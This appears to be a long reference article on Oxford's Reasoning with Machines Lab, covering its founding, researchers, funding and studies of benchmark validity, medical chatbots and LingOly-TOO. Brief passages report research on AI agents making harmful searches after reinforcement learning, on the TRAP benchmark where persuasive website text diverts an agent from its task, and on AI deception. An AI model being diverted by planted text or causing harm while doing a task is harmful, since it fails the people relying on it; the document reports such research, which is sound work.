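# Oxford's Reasoning with Machines Lab (OxRML): Founding, People and Research

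## How the lab formed and what it set out to study

The Reasoning with Machines Lab (OxRML) is a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a department of the University of Oxford. Adam Mahdi, an associate professor who trained as an applied mathematician, leads it. The group studies how to test AI language systems, how those systems reason, and how people fare when they rely on them.

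The lab mainly studies large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. Researchers usually compare LLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its scores are evidence about the ability or property its makers claim to measure. For instance, a high mark on a medical licensing exam is good evidence that a model can answer exam questions, but weaker evidence that it can help a sick person decide whether to call an ambulance.

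Testing matters because most people who must decide whether to use a model cannot inspect it. In its profile of Ryan Kearns, a doctoral student in the lab, the Oxford Internet Institute calls benchmarks "our best resource for characterising AI system capabilities". If benchmarks are faulty, a hospital or ministry choosing a model has little other evidence to rely on. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, a comment on the university's news site, Osborne and Barez (2026), also at Oxford, stressed the urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

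### Mahdi's route to the OII

Mahdi worked in mathematics and medicine before he turned to language models. Before joining the OII, he was a Research Assistant Professor at North Carolina State University, a Visiting Fellow at the Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cambridge and a Research Fellow at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, according to his current OII staff profile, *Dr Adam Mahdi*. He joined the OII in October 2021 as a Departmental Research Lecturer and immediately took charge of its DPhil programme in Social Data Science (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD). He has held his present post since April 2022 and was also Director of Graduate Studies from November 2022 to January 2025.

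According to an older version of the same Oxford Internet Institute (OII) staff page, *Dr Adam Mahdi*, Mahdi took his MSc and PhD in applied mathematics at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. In 2020, the year before he moved to the OII, he founded the OxCOVID19 Project with funding from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. He led 15 researchers and academics who assembled a large public database for studying how well governments' public health measures worked against the pandemic. He was also interested in what he called opportunistic methods, which search data the National Health Service routinely collects for signs of illness beyond the reason for the patient's visit. His listed research interests were digital health, machine learning, healthcare policy and data science, but not language models.

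### From heart signals to exam questions

In his first years at the OII, Mahdi published a series of papers on medical signals, most of them with Felix Krones of the OII and Ben Walker and Terry Lyons of Oxford's Mathematical Institute. The team entered the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge three years in a row. The organisers of this annual competition release part of a medical dataset, set a prediction task, and score every team's program on data they have kept back.

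The 2022 task was to detect heart murmurs in sound recordings, most of them from children, collected in northeast Brazil. Walker, Krones and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Bayesian ResNet*, turned each recording into images of its frequencies over time and trained two image-recognition networks on them. They came fourth of 40. They also tried adding each patient's age, sex and other data, which raised plain accuracy from 0.762 to 0.820 on patients they had set aside themselves but lowered the competition score from 0.780 to 0.749. The organisers' formula gave a patient with a murmur five times the weight of a patient without one, and the extra data had mainly helped with the healthy majority.

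A year later, entrants in the competition had to predict which patients in a coma after cardiac arrest would recover. Wrongly predicting a poor outcome can lead doctors to withdraw life support, so the organisers capped such errors at 5% and scored programs on the share of poor outcomes they correctly predicted within that limit. Krones, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Learning Approach to Predicting Neurological Recovery From Coma After Cardiac Arrest*, combined clinical records with recordings of brain activity. Their model scored 0.627 on the organisers' validation patients but 0.53 on the final hidden test, and they acknowledged that making the method robust was still an open problem.

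The team won the main task of the 2024 round, which was to recover electrocardiogram (ECG) signals from images of paper printouts. *Combining Hough Transform and Deep Learning Approaches to Reconstruct ECG Signals* (Krones, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes how they straightened each image, trained a network to pick out the individual traces, and converted the pixels back into a signal. Their program scored 12.15 on a signal-to-noise scale, more than double the runner-up's score. A flat line scores zero on this scale, and the program did worse than that on mobile phone photos and computer screenshots. Two more elaborate versions, trained on more images, did worse than the simple one on the hidden data.

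In a small, well-run competition, the team had encountered several of the problems that the lab now studies in language models. Mahdi has not said in the papers or the profiles that these gaps between one test and the next led him to study testing.

The language work had begun before the ECG win. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), including Krones and Mahdi, first posted *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* in October 2023 under a different title. They collected 874 multiple-choice questions from five sittings of the Polish medical licensing exam. In the March 2024 version, which Bean lists in *publications* on a personal site, they tested eight LLMs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82%, and the next four models scored around 63%. By October 2024 the team had expanded the test to 16 models, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 84.2%, compared with a human average of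 82.1%.

About 8,000 people take the Polish exam at each sitting, and results are available for every question, which is an advantage over the usual medical benchmarks. This let the team examine which questions a model got right as well as how many. The seven leading models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.39 to 0.58. Correlations with average human scores were lower, from 0.20 to 0.29, though the two ranges are only loosely comparable because a model's answer is right or wrong while the human figure is a percentage. If this pattern holds, asking a second model to check the first is less of a safeguard than it seems, but Bean and colleagues called the evidence of shared strengths and weaknesses weak. They also cautioned that nobody becomes a doctor by passing this exam alone, so a pass does not establish medical proficiency.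 This is a point about construct validity, although they did not use the term.

In August 2024, Yang, Bean and colleagues used the same 874 questions again in *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*. They studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and tested whether the order of those examples matters, as it may for a student. They compared random order with five orders from teaching practice, such as easy questions before hard ones or a steady rotation of topics. With four models, three test sets and two ways of rating difficulty, they produced 144 fine-tuned models.

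The gains were small, with the best order for each test set beating random order by about one percentage point on average and by 1.81 points at most. No order was best in every case. When the difficulty ratings came from human results, putting easy questions first helped two of the models and hurt the other two. Yang and colleagues concluded that a finding from a single model should not be treated as a finding about models in general, as it often had been in earlier work. Even the small gains need some care, because the model that benefited most was TinyLlama, the smallest, and its average under random order was 20.4%, roughly the score expected from guessing.

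### A name without a founding date

Neither the Oxford Internet Institute's (OII) page on the group nor the lab's own research and contact pages give a founding date, and there seems to be no public launch notice. The earliest traceable dated use of the name is in the OII's *OII researchers to explore LLM interpretability at EMNLP 2025* (31 October 2025), which announced two papers by lab members at a conference on language processing. In it, Mahdi speaks of "our Lab" as already established, and the OII describes a research programme already under way.

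The group was therefore working under this name before the end of October 2025, but it is unclear for how long. Mayne, a member of the lab, names it on his undated personal page, *Harry Mayne*, written in the second year of a doctorate that began in 2023. This suggests the name was in use at some point between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, but the evidence is weak because people seldom update every line of such a page at once. The group may have used an earlier name, since the code for the fine-tuning study of August 2024 is in a GitHub account called "Oxford-AI-for-Society". The lab now has its own account.

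The lab's name has varied. The OII heads its group page "Reasoning with Machines AI Lab", while the lab's *Contact* page has "Reasoning with Machines Lab (RML)" above the OII's address in St Giles'.

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) took some time to update its description of Mahdi's research. It still listed his interests as digital health and machine learning in the social sciences, and his project as OxCOVID19, in a version of its *Research Programme on AI & Work* that included news from 9 November 2025. It had already announced the lab's work at EMNLP by then. In a later version, which included news from April 2026, the OII gives his focus as AI evaluation, benchmarking, safety and human–AI interaction, and lists healthcare as one of several "high-stakes domains" alongside science, law and policy.

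### The stated aims and the work behind them

The lab's aims have also shifted. On its undated group page, *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab*, the Oxford Internet Institute puts benchmarking first and describes two approaches to it. One is human-computer interaction, here the study of how people use AI systems. The other is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts, for example by finding which artificial neurons are active when it produces an insult. The page lists four research areas: benchmarks for reasoning, how LLMs fail, how people interpret and rely on AI reasoning, and tests that change over time so that they do not become outdated.

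The October 2025 announcement and the Reasoning with Machines Lab's *Research* page both list four research areas: LLM evaluation, AI safety, mechanistic interpretability and human–LLM interaction. Mahdi's current profile includes all of these except mechanistic interpretability, and adds "agentic AI for science". In an agentic system, a model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions such as searching a database or running code and using the results to decide what to do next.

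| Aim | Group page (undated) | October 2025 | Mahdi's current profile | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and benchmarking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review of benchmarks; LingOly-TOO |
| Human–LLM interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medical study with about 1,300 people |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes, as a method | Yes | No | Study of how training reduces toxic output |
| AI safety | Not named | Yes | Yes | The same toxicity study |
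| Agentic AI for science | No | No | Yes | AgentSLR; MADQA |

The group page has no date and may not be the oldest of these statements, so it is less certain that the lab later added safety as a named aim than that it later added agentic science. Interpretability has become less prominent, but the lab's research page still includes it, along with particular techniques for reading and steering a model's internal states.

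The lab has done the most work on evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute announced the lab's systematic review of benchmarks in November 2025. In April 2026, the institute presented LingOly-TOO, a set of reasoning puzzles designed so that a model cannot score by remembering answers, with Mahdi as senior author. The lab's work on human–LLM interaction consists mainly of one large experiment in which members of the public used chatbots to judge medical symptoms.

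Yushi Yang, a DPhil student in the lab, and four co-authors studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. They traced its effect on toxic output to shifts in four groups of neurons, and reproduced the effect by editing those groups directly. This is safety research that uses interpretability methods, so crediting the lab with a separate body of work under each heading would count it twice. The lab also lists constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles, as a safety topic, but neither paper in the October 2025 announcement deals with it.

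Work on the newest aim has already produced code and a paper. The Reasoning with Machines Lab has three public repositories on GitHub. One holds its website, and another is MADQA, a benchmark for agentic systems that answer questions from documents containing both images and text. The third, AgentSLR, accompanies a paper that evaluates AI on systematic reviews in epidemiology, in which researchers gather and weigh all the published studies on a question about disease.

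## The lab's researchers, partners and place in the Oxford Internet Institute

Doctoral students do much of the lab's work. DPhil students at the OII were the first authors on the benchmark review, the medical experiment, the toxicity study and LingOly-TOO. These papers have many other authors, so co-authorship doesn't reliably show who belongs to the lab. Harry Mayne, Ryan Kearns and Yushi Yang are members, according to the OII or the students. Andrew Bean is just as closely linked to the lab, since Mahdi co-supervises him and he led two of its main studies, but he also belongs to another OII group.

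### The doctoral students

Bean was first author of the benchmark review and the medical experiment. According to his online CV, he studied applied mathematics at Yale, then spent four years at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he developed algorithms for trading bonds. He came to the OII for an MSc, wrote a thesis on teaching AI to cooperate with human partners, and began his DPhil in 2022. Mahdi and Luc Rocher, another associate professor at the OII, jointly advise him.

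Bean is also a member of Rocher's research group, Synthetic Society. The group's page on him, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Andrew Bean*, lists his subject as building and evaluating AI agents through experiments with users. His main Oxford Internet Institute profile lists it as cooperative AI, the study of how people and AI systems can work together. The medical experiment fits both descriptions because it measured how well people and chatbots performed together.

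Some of Bean's best-known work came from outside the lab. His personal page, *Andrew M. Bean*, lists PRISM, a project that collected feedback on LLMs from a wide range of people and won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024. The page also lists the first LingOly benchmark, with Bean as first author and Mayne as third. Mahdi was not an author of either paper but was senior author of the sequel, LingOly-TOO.

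Mayne researches whether LLMs can reliably explain their own decisions in ordinary language. He studied economics at Cambridge before taking the OII's MSc, where he won the prize for the best thesis. His thesis sorted intensive care patients into subgroups of similar patients for different levels of treatment. An early OII profile gave his doctoral subject as AI in healthcare, but he has since moved from medical data to language models, as Mahdi did.

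Mayne began his DPhil in September 2023. His supervisors are Mahdi and Jakob Foerster, who is in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. On his personal page, Mayne writes that explanations could be a way to monitor advanced AI and that mechanistic interpretability is less of a priority for now. He is also looking for training methods that would make models' explanations more trustworthy, according to his entry on his doctoral training partnership's site.

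Kearns studies how metrology, the science of measurement, applies to AI. The Oxford Internet Institute lists Kearns's degrees in computer science and philosophy from Stanford and past work as a founding data scientist at Monte Carlo Data. Mahdi supervised Kearns's MSc thesis at the OII and now advises the DPhil, which began in October 2025. Kearns also has a student affiliation with Oxford's philosophers through the Laboratory for Human-Centered AI at the Institute for Ethics in AI.

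Any single benchmark may be faulty, so in the MSc thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) asked whether results from many benchmarks can together show what a model can do. Psychologists treat people's test scores as imperfect signs of a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply this method to LLMs, however, the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for the model's size. Computer scientists have instead adapted scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but their method doesn't account for errors in the benchmarks.

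Kearns combined the two methods so that a model's size helps to predict its abilities, and its abilities predict its scores, with some room for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined method predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method did. However, pooling benchmarks will not remove a fault that they all share, such as leaked answers that raise scores.

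Yushi Yang studies post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. She looks at what this changes inside the model and how far it makes the model safer. She has a first degree in mathematics and statistics from Warwick and master's degrees from Oxford and Imperial College London, and started her DPhil in September 2023, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile, *Yushi Yang*. Neither this profile nor her personal page, also titled *Yushi Yang*, lists a supervisor, but Mahdi is a co-author of all seven papers on her page and is listed last on six, the usual place for the senior researcher.

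Her recent papers are about agents. In one, under review in 2026, she and four co-authors found that training models with reinforcement learning to use a search tool could lead them to make harmful searches over several steps. In 2026 she was also a research intern at Meta Superintelligence Labs, on a team that studies agents and reinforcement learning.

### Co-authors, visitors and postdocs

Karolina Korgul, a DPhil student who studies manipulation, deception and strategic behaviour by AI systems, is probably also a member of the lab. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile lists Mahdi and Chris Russell, another OII academic, in the same way that Bean's lists his two advisers, and she presented LingOly-TOO with Kearns in April 2026. However, the OII has not explicitly said that she belongs to the lab, and it did not name her when it identified Mayne and Yang as members in October 2025.

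The evidence is weaker for two other DPhil students, Jude Khouja and Guy Parsons, whose Oxford Internet Institute profiles do not mention the lab. Both started in September 2023. Khouja was first author of LingOly-TOO, but his doctoral subject is how to build models with social skills, according to the institute's *Jude Khouja*. Parsons, a co-author of the medical experiment, is an intensive care doctor who also leads the clinical side of a health AI business at Deloitte, according to the institute's *Dr Guy Parsons*.

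Lingyi Yang, the second author of LingOly-TOO, works elsewhere in the university. The Mathematical Institute's page on Yang lists Yang as a postdoctoral researcher in the mathematics of data science. Yang's earlier co-authors include Terry Lyons, who worked with Mahdi on the heart-signal papers.

The Oxford Internet Institute lists Sebastian Petric as a visiting member of the lab's team. He has been a Visiting Policy Fellow since October 2024 and came from asset management, with research interests in financial instability and emerging markets, according to the institute's *Sebastian Petric*. It is unclear what he has worked on with the lab.

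The lab seems to have had no postdoctoral researcher of its own. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Research staff* page does not connect any of the institute's postdocs with the lab, although the page is undated and may be old. It lists Eoin Delaney, a co-author of Mayne's 2025 paper on explanations, as a postdoc on a separate project, Trustworthiness Auditing in AI.

There is also no public sign that Bean, Mayne, Kearns or Yang had finished a doctorate by December 2026. Bean and Mayne are probably closest to finishing. The OII described Bean as a doctoral researcher in February 2026, when he was in his fourth year, and Mayne has given 2026 as the last year of his doctorate and scholarship. When they leave, the lab will lose the two researchers listed first on its two largest studies and its work on explanations.

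### Joining the lab and paying for the work

Students join the Reasoning with Machines Lab through two OII degrees, the MSc and the DPhil in Social Data Science. Applications are usually due in early January for entry in September. Bean, Mayne and Kearns all took the MSc before starting their doctorates, while Yang came with master's degrees from other departments. According to the OII, Mahdi teaches a course on applied machine learning with LLMs. Bean has mentored MSc students and junior doctoral students.

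Most of the funding that the researchers have disclosed supports people rather than projects.

| Source of support | Recipient | Person or project |
|---|---|---|
| Clarendon scholarships, for top applicants to Oxford | Bean, Kearns, Korgul | People |
| Economic and Social Research Council, the UK's public funder of social science | Mayne | Person |
| Cosmos Institute fellowship | Kearns | Person |
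| Jesus College Old Members' Scholarship | Kearns | Person |
| OII Scholarship for Exceptional Merit | Yushi Yang | Person |
| OII Research Programme on AI & Work | Bean, Mahdi | People, for the benchmark review |
| OII Research Programme on AI, Government, and Policy | Medical experiment | Project |
| Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies | Medical experiment | Project |
| MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks | Medical experiment | Project (help with software) |

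The role of the OII's own programmes is the hardest to establish. The OII's press release on the benchmark review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), credits the AI & Work programme with supporting Bean and Mahdi. The review itself, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), credits the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, with supporting Bean and does not mention the programme.

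Accounts of the medical experiment's funding differ in a similar way. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) write that the AI, Government, and Policy programme, which the foundation funds, supported the research. According to the funding statement in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, an OII programme with the same backer partly supported Mahdi and Bean themselves. The foundation's money has probably reached the lab under several names, so counting each programme as a separate funder would overstate the number of funders.

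Prolific helped pay for the medical experiment and recruited its participants. Each participant received £2.25, so payments to the 1,298 people in the final sample came to about £2,900. The researchers stated that the funders had no role in designing the study or analysing the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's page for the wider project, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Self-Diagnosis*, lists the Clarendon Fund as a second funder, which may just refer to Bean's scholarship.

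### What the partners contributed

Rebecca Payne, a GP at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences and at Bangor University, was the lead medical practitioner for the medical experiment and second author of the paper on it, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Seven doctors with an average of 24 years in practice helped to prepare the experiment. Three revised ten descriptions of patients until they agreed on what each patient should do. The other four, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

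MLCommons helped the team use Dynabench, the online platform where they collected the data. Four of the paper's eleven authors, including Bean, had already worked together on PRISM. Another author, Lionel Tarassenko, works at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, where Mahdi used to work.

For the benchmark review, the partners mainly contributed expert readers. The team divided 522 papers among 29 reviewers by expertise. The authors came from 14 institutions, including EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne), Stanford, Yale, the Technical University of Munich and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One author, Adel Bibi, also received a safety grant from the AI Security Institute.

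In the press release, Mahdi described the project as "bringing together leading AI labs". The 14 institutions include one well-known non-profit laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI, but none of the companies that sell the leading models. Their absence makes the review more independent of them, though it also means that nobody who builds tests at those companies took part on their employer's behalf.

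Rocher shared the senior role on the review with Mahdi. Synthetic Society also presents the paper as its own work, and its page for *Measuring what matters* lists four of the authors as members: Bean, Sofia Hafner, Lujain Ibrahim and Rocher. Rocher was also an author of the medical experiment and brought support from the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation. Both studies are therefore joint work between two OII groups.

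Foerster's known contribution is supervision, as he did not co-write Mayne's seven-author 2025 paper on explanations. Russell did, and he also worked with Mahdi, Korgul and Yushi Yang on TRAP, a benchmark that tests whether persuasive text on a website can divert an AI agent from its task.

### Among the OII's other AI groups

The research group closest to the lab is Synthetic Society, which studies how data and algorithms affect society. The Oxford Internet Institute's *People* lists eight current members, including Alex Edmonds, a postdoctoral researcher. Their interests extend well beyond language models. Juliette Zaccour, for example, works on data access, privacy-protecting technologies and algorithm auditing, according to the institute's *DPhil students*.

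Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, also at the OII, approach AI through law and ethics. In 2017 they and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. Mayne applied this idea from the OII's legal research to model testing in a 2025 study of whether LLMs can give accurate counterfactual explanations of their own answers.

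The OII's list of papers for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, gives a rough measure of the lab's place in the institute. The list, from April 2026, featured five papers. Mahdi was senior author of two, LingOly-TOO and a second study by Mayne on models' explanations of themselves. Russell was senior author of another two, each by one of his students. William Lugoloobi used signals inside a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then sent each question to the model best suited to it. Ryan Brown used a large model's internal signals to train a smaller one. Paul Röttger was senior author of the fifth, which introduced SimBench, a test of how well LLMs imitate human behaviour.

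By this count, the lab had as many papers as Russell's students and one more than Röttger. Russell's students also study how models work internally, so the lab is not the only OII group that does. But the list is a narrow measure. Five of the researchers involved, including Mayne and Kearns, wrote it, and three of the papers were for workshops, which usually review submissions less strictly than the main conference. A machine learning conference is also a poor place to look for legal and ethical research, and neither Wachter nor Mittelstadt appears on the list.

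## Evidence from reviewing benchmarks and building new ones

The lab's broadest evidence about benchmarks comes from the 2025 systematic review, in which Bean and colleagues asked how often the makers of LLM benchmarks give good evidence of construct validity.

The review started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed 1,251 that did not create a benchmark, 92 that needed media other than text and images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. The 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522, rejected 77 and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the other 445.

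To check the screening, the team sorted a random 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine papers that belonged in the review, along with two that did not. Nine papers are too few to estimate how many relevant ones it discarded overall.

### From phenomenon to claim

The reviewers' questions followed the steps of making and using a benchmark. Researchers start with a phenomenon, the ability or property they want to measure. They choose a task for the model and a metric for scoring its answers, then use the scores to support a claim about the phenomenon.

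In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it is identical to the correct one. The claim that a high-scoring model can solve school maths problems stays close to the task, but the claim that it can reason logically goes much further and needs more evidence.

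Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and the team used them to write its questions. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible measure at first sight, and content validity if its questions cover every important part of the phenomenon. Ecological validity is how closely the task resembles real use, and predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance. In the lab's medical experiment, benchmarks had poor predictive validity because models' scores did not predict how well people did with the models' help. Convergent validity means scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they agree less with scores from tests of different abilities.

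Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

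The Oxford Internet Institute's press release is less precise about definitions, stating that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". By the paper's count, only about 22% gave no definition. The "half" may come from the paper's appendix, where reviewers marked the phenomenon as contested in 225 of 455 entries. But a contested definition can still be clear, for example if the makers of a harmlessness test list exactly which answers count as harmful.

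### Eight recommendations and a worked example

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What benchmark makers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and what it leaves out | Clear, but mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
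| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether other skills, such as formatting, affect scores | Also requires arithmetic; its makers gave their own model a calculator |
| Use a representative dataset | Sample questions from the whole range of the task | Varied questions, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what came from older tests and its flaws | All questions were new |
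| Prepare for contamination | Look for leaks and keep some questions secret | Needs a secret set; models do worse on new, similar questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report sample size and uncertainty | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | Study which mistakes models make and why | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the scores support the claim | Compares itself with other maths sets, but says little about reasoning in general |

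They concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, although contamination has probably helped to raise scores over time.

The advice on statistics matters most when scores are close. If two models score 62% and 65% on 400 independent questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, roughly how much it would vary by chance with a fresh set of 400 questions. The difference between the scores has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400), or about 3.4 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to +10 points, so researchers could not tell from these scores which model is better.

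This calculation assumes that the two models' successes are unrelated. If both models tend to get the same questions right, as leading models did on the Polish medical exam, the comparison is more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.4 points, which is still too large to establish which model is better. Without correlation, the test would need about 2,060 questions for a three-point lead to be twice its standard error.

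### How reliable the review's figures are

The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, which may not be the ones developers rely on now. Its search missed papers that used another word for "benchmark" in their titles and abstracts, and tests that companies released without a conference paper.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers often disagreed. Pairs of reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement, measured by the Brennan–Prediger kappa, averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if both reviewers answered at random. Bean and colleagues described this level of agreement as moderate.

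Reviewers agreed much less on some of the questions behind the headline figures. On whether a paper explicitly defined its phenomenon, they gave the same answer only 53.7% of the time (kappa 0.073), which is barely better than chance, and the 78.2% figure depends on this question. The kappa was 0.305 for whether a paper assessed its benchmark's validity, and the published table has no entry for the question on statistics. Bean later read through all 445 sets of answers, which may have removed some inconsistencies, but another group of experts could easily have arrived at different percentages.

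The checklist has also not yet been shown to lead to better benchmarks. Researchers could test this by coding papers from 2026 onwards with the same questions, ideally after agreeing on what counts as a definition. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite the review in *LINGOLY-TOO* when they discuss how to score partly correct answers, but several of them also worked on the review, so this is not independent adoption.

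### Looking for abilities behind the scores

A checklist deals with one benchmark at a time, but in the MSc thesis on combining benchmarks, Kearns looked for convergent and discriminant validity across many tests at once. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz.

The latent factor model, which Kearns took from psychology, expresses this idea as x = Lf + e. The list of one model's test scores is x, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities. L is a table showing how much each ability counts towards each score, and e is the error specific to each test, such as the effect of confusing wording. A score on a word problem might depend heavily on arithmetic, slightly on vocabulary and partly on this error. Researchers know only the scores, so they estimate the rest from how the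 scores vary together across many models.

Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Models that did well on one group tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after allowing for the models' size. In a standard latent factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and this factor was correlated with size.

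Kearns's combined method adds size to this model and lets scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It spread the variation across three main factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the curve broke up the dominant factor, although Kearns credited the inclusion of size.

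The improvement in prediction is also uncertain. Kearns left out each group of problems in turn and used the others to predict the top fifth of scores on the omitted group. The combined method had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the scaling-law method, and did better on 12 of the 19 groups. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single group, on temporal sequences. All 19 groups were multiple-choice tasks from the same benchmark, so the thesis does not show that the method works on very different tests.

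Correlations can show that several tests measure something in common, but not what it is. Skill at multiple-choice questions, for example, could also make scores rise together. Even high scores on every abstract puzzle would not show that a model can do someone's taxes.

The choice of models matters too. In an earlier study using the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns removed only those with missing results. If many of Kearns's 4,395 models are near copies of each other, they provide less evidence than 4,395 distinct models would.

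### Puzzles in altered spelling

Benchmark designers can deal with contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, by writing questions that a model cannot answer from memory. LingOly, the 2024 benchmark that Bean led, used puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle has a few words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, from which the solver has to work out the rules. LingOly has 1,133 questions from 90 of the puzzles, at five levels of difficulty, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025).

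Bean's team also gave models the questions with essential information removed. The models could not solve these by reasoning, so any correct answers had to come from memory, prior knowledge or luck. The results suggested some contamination even for languages with few speakers.

Khouja and colleagues went further with LingOly-TOO and tried to stop prior knowledge from helping at all. They used orthographic obfuscation, which alters a puzzle's spelling so that the reasoning stays the same but memorised knowledge helps less.

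In an invented example, *telu* means "house", *teluni* "houses", *kemo* "river", *kemoni* "rivers" and *pilo* "bird". The plural ending is *-ni*, so "birds" is *piloni*. If the letters are then swapped consistently, so that every *n* becomes *m*, every *i* becomes *u*, and so on, the words become *kosa*, *kosamu*, *poni*, *ponimu* and *tusi*, and the answer becomes *tusimu*. The solver still has to find the plural ending and add it, but can no longer get the answer just from knowing the original language.

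Swapping letters at random could make a puzzle in a real language impossible by hiding the patterns needed to solve it. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which is correct. The team therefore wrote separate rules for each of 82 puzzles, treated letter combinations such as "sh" as single units, and left names and helpful loanwords unchanged. The original puzzles and up to six altered versions of each gave 6,995 questions. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still worked.

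The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. GPT-5 scored highest on the altered ones, at 48%, but it scored only 31% on the hardest level. Some of the largest drops were in widely spoken languages, including 59 points each on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one.

Other results suggest that models had relied on knowing the languages. With the essential information missing, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the altered ones. It got one of the original questions right by translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Models also did worse on altered versions of five puzzles from the 2025 competition. These puzzles were not yet online, so models could not have memorised the answers. Knowledge of the language can therefore raise scores even without contamination.

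Khouja and colleagues gave no credit for partly correct answers, because a model can get close by copying words from the puzzle. In Ulwa, for example, the word for "iguana" is *kahma* and "your iguana", addressed to several people, is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which is close in spelling but has the wrong ending in the wrong place.

### Does odd spelling make the puzzles harder?

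Unfamiliar spelling might make a puzzle harder even for someone who never knew the language. To measure this, the team randomly assigned 172 people to original or altered versions of six fairly easy puzzles. People scored 5.7 points lower on the altered versions. On the same puzzles, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points overall, but by only 5.8 points for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

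Khouja and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models had narrowed the gap between original and altered puzzles. But these models' scores fell about as much as people's did, so the odd spelling alone could explain the drop on these six puzzles. The fall from 59% to 48% on the full test therefore does not isolate how much the best models' scores depend on prior knowledge. Spelling is a less convincing explanation for a 59-point drop in Japanese, and the trial did not measure how much odd spelling affects people on hard puzzles.

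The team also tested a more technical explanation, that unusual spelling may lead LLMs to split text into unhelpful tokens. Tokens are the chunks in which LLMs process text, often whole words or common strings of letters. Splitting the words into single letters did not help Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, which scored 5.0% on the altered puzzles with its usual tokens and 3.5% with single letters. However, the model scored below 9% in every condition, so the experiment is weak evidence about much stronger models.

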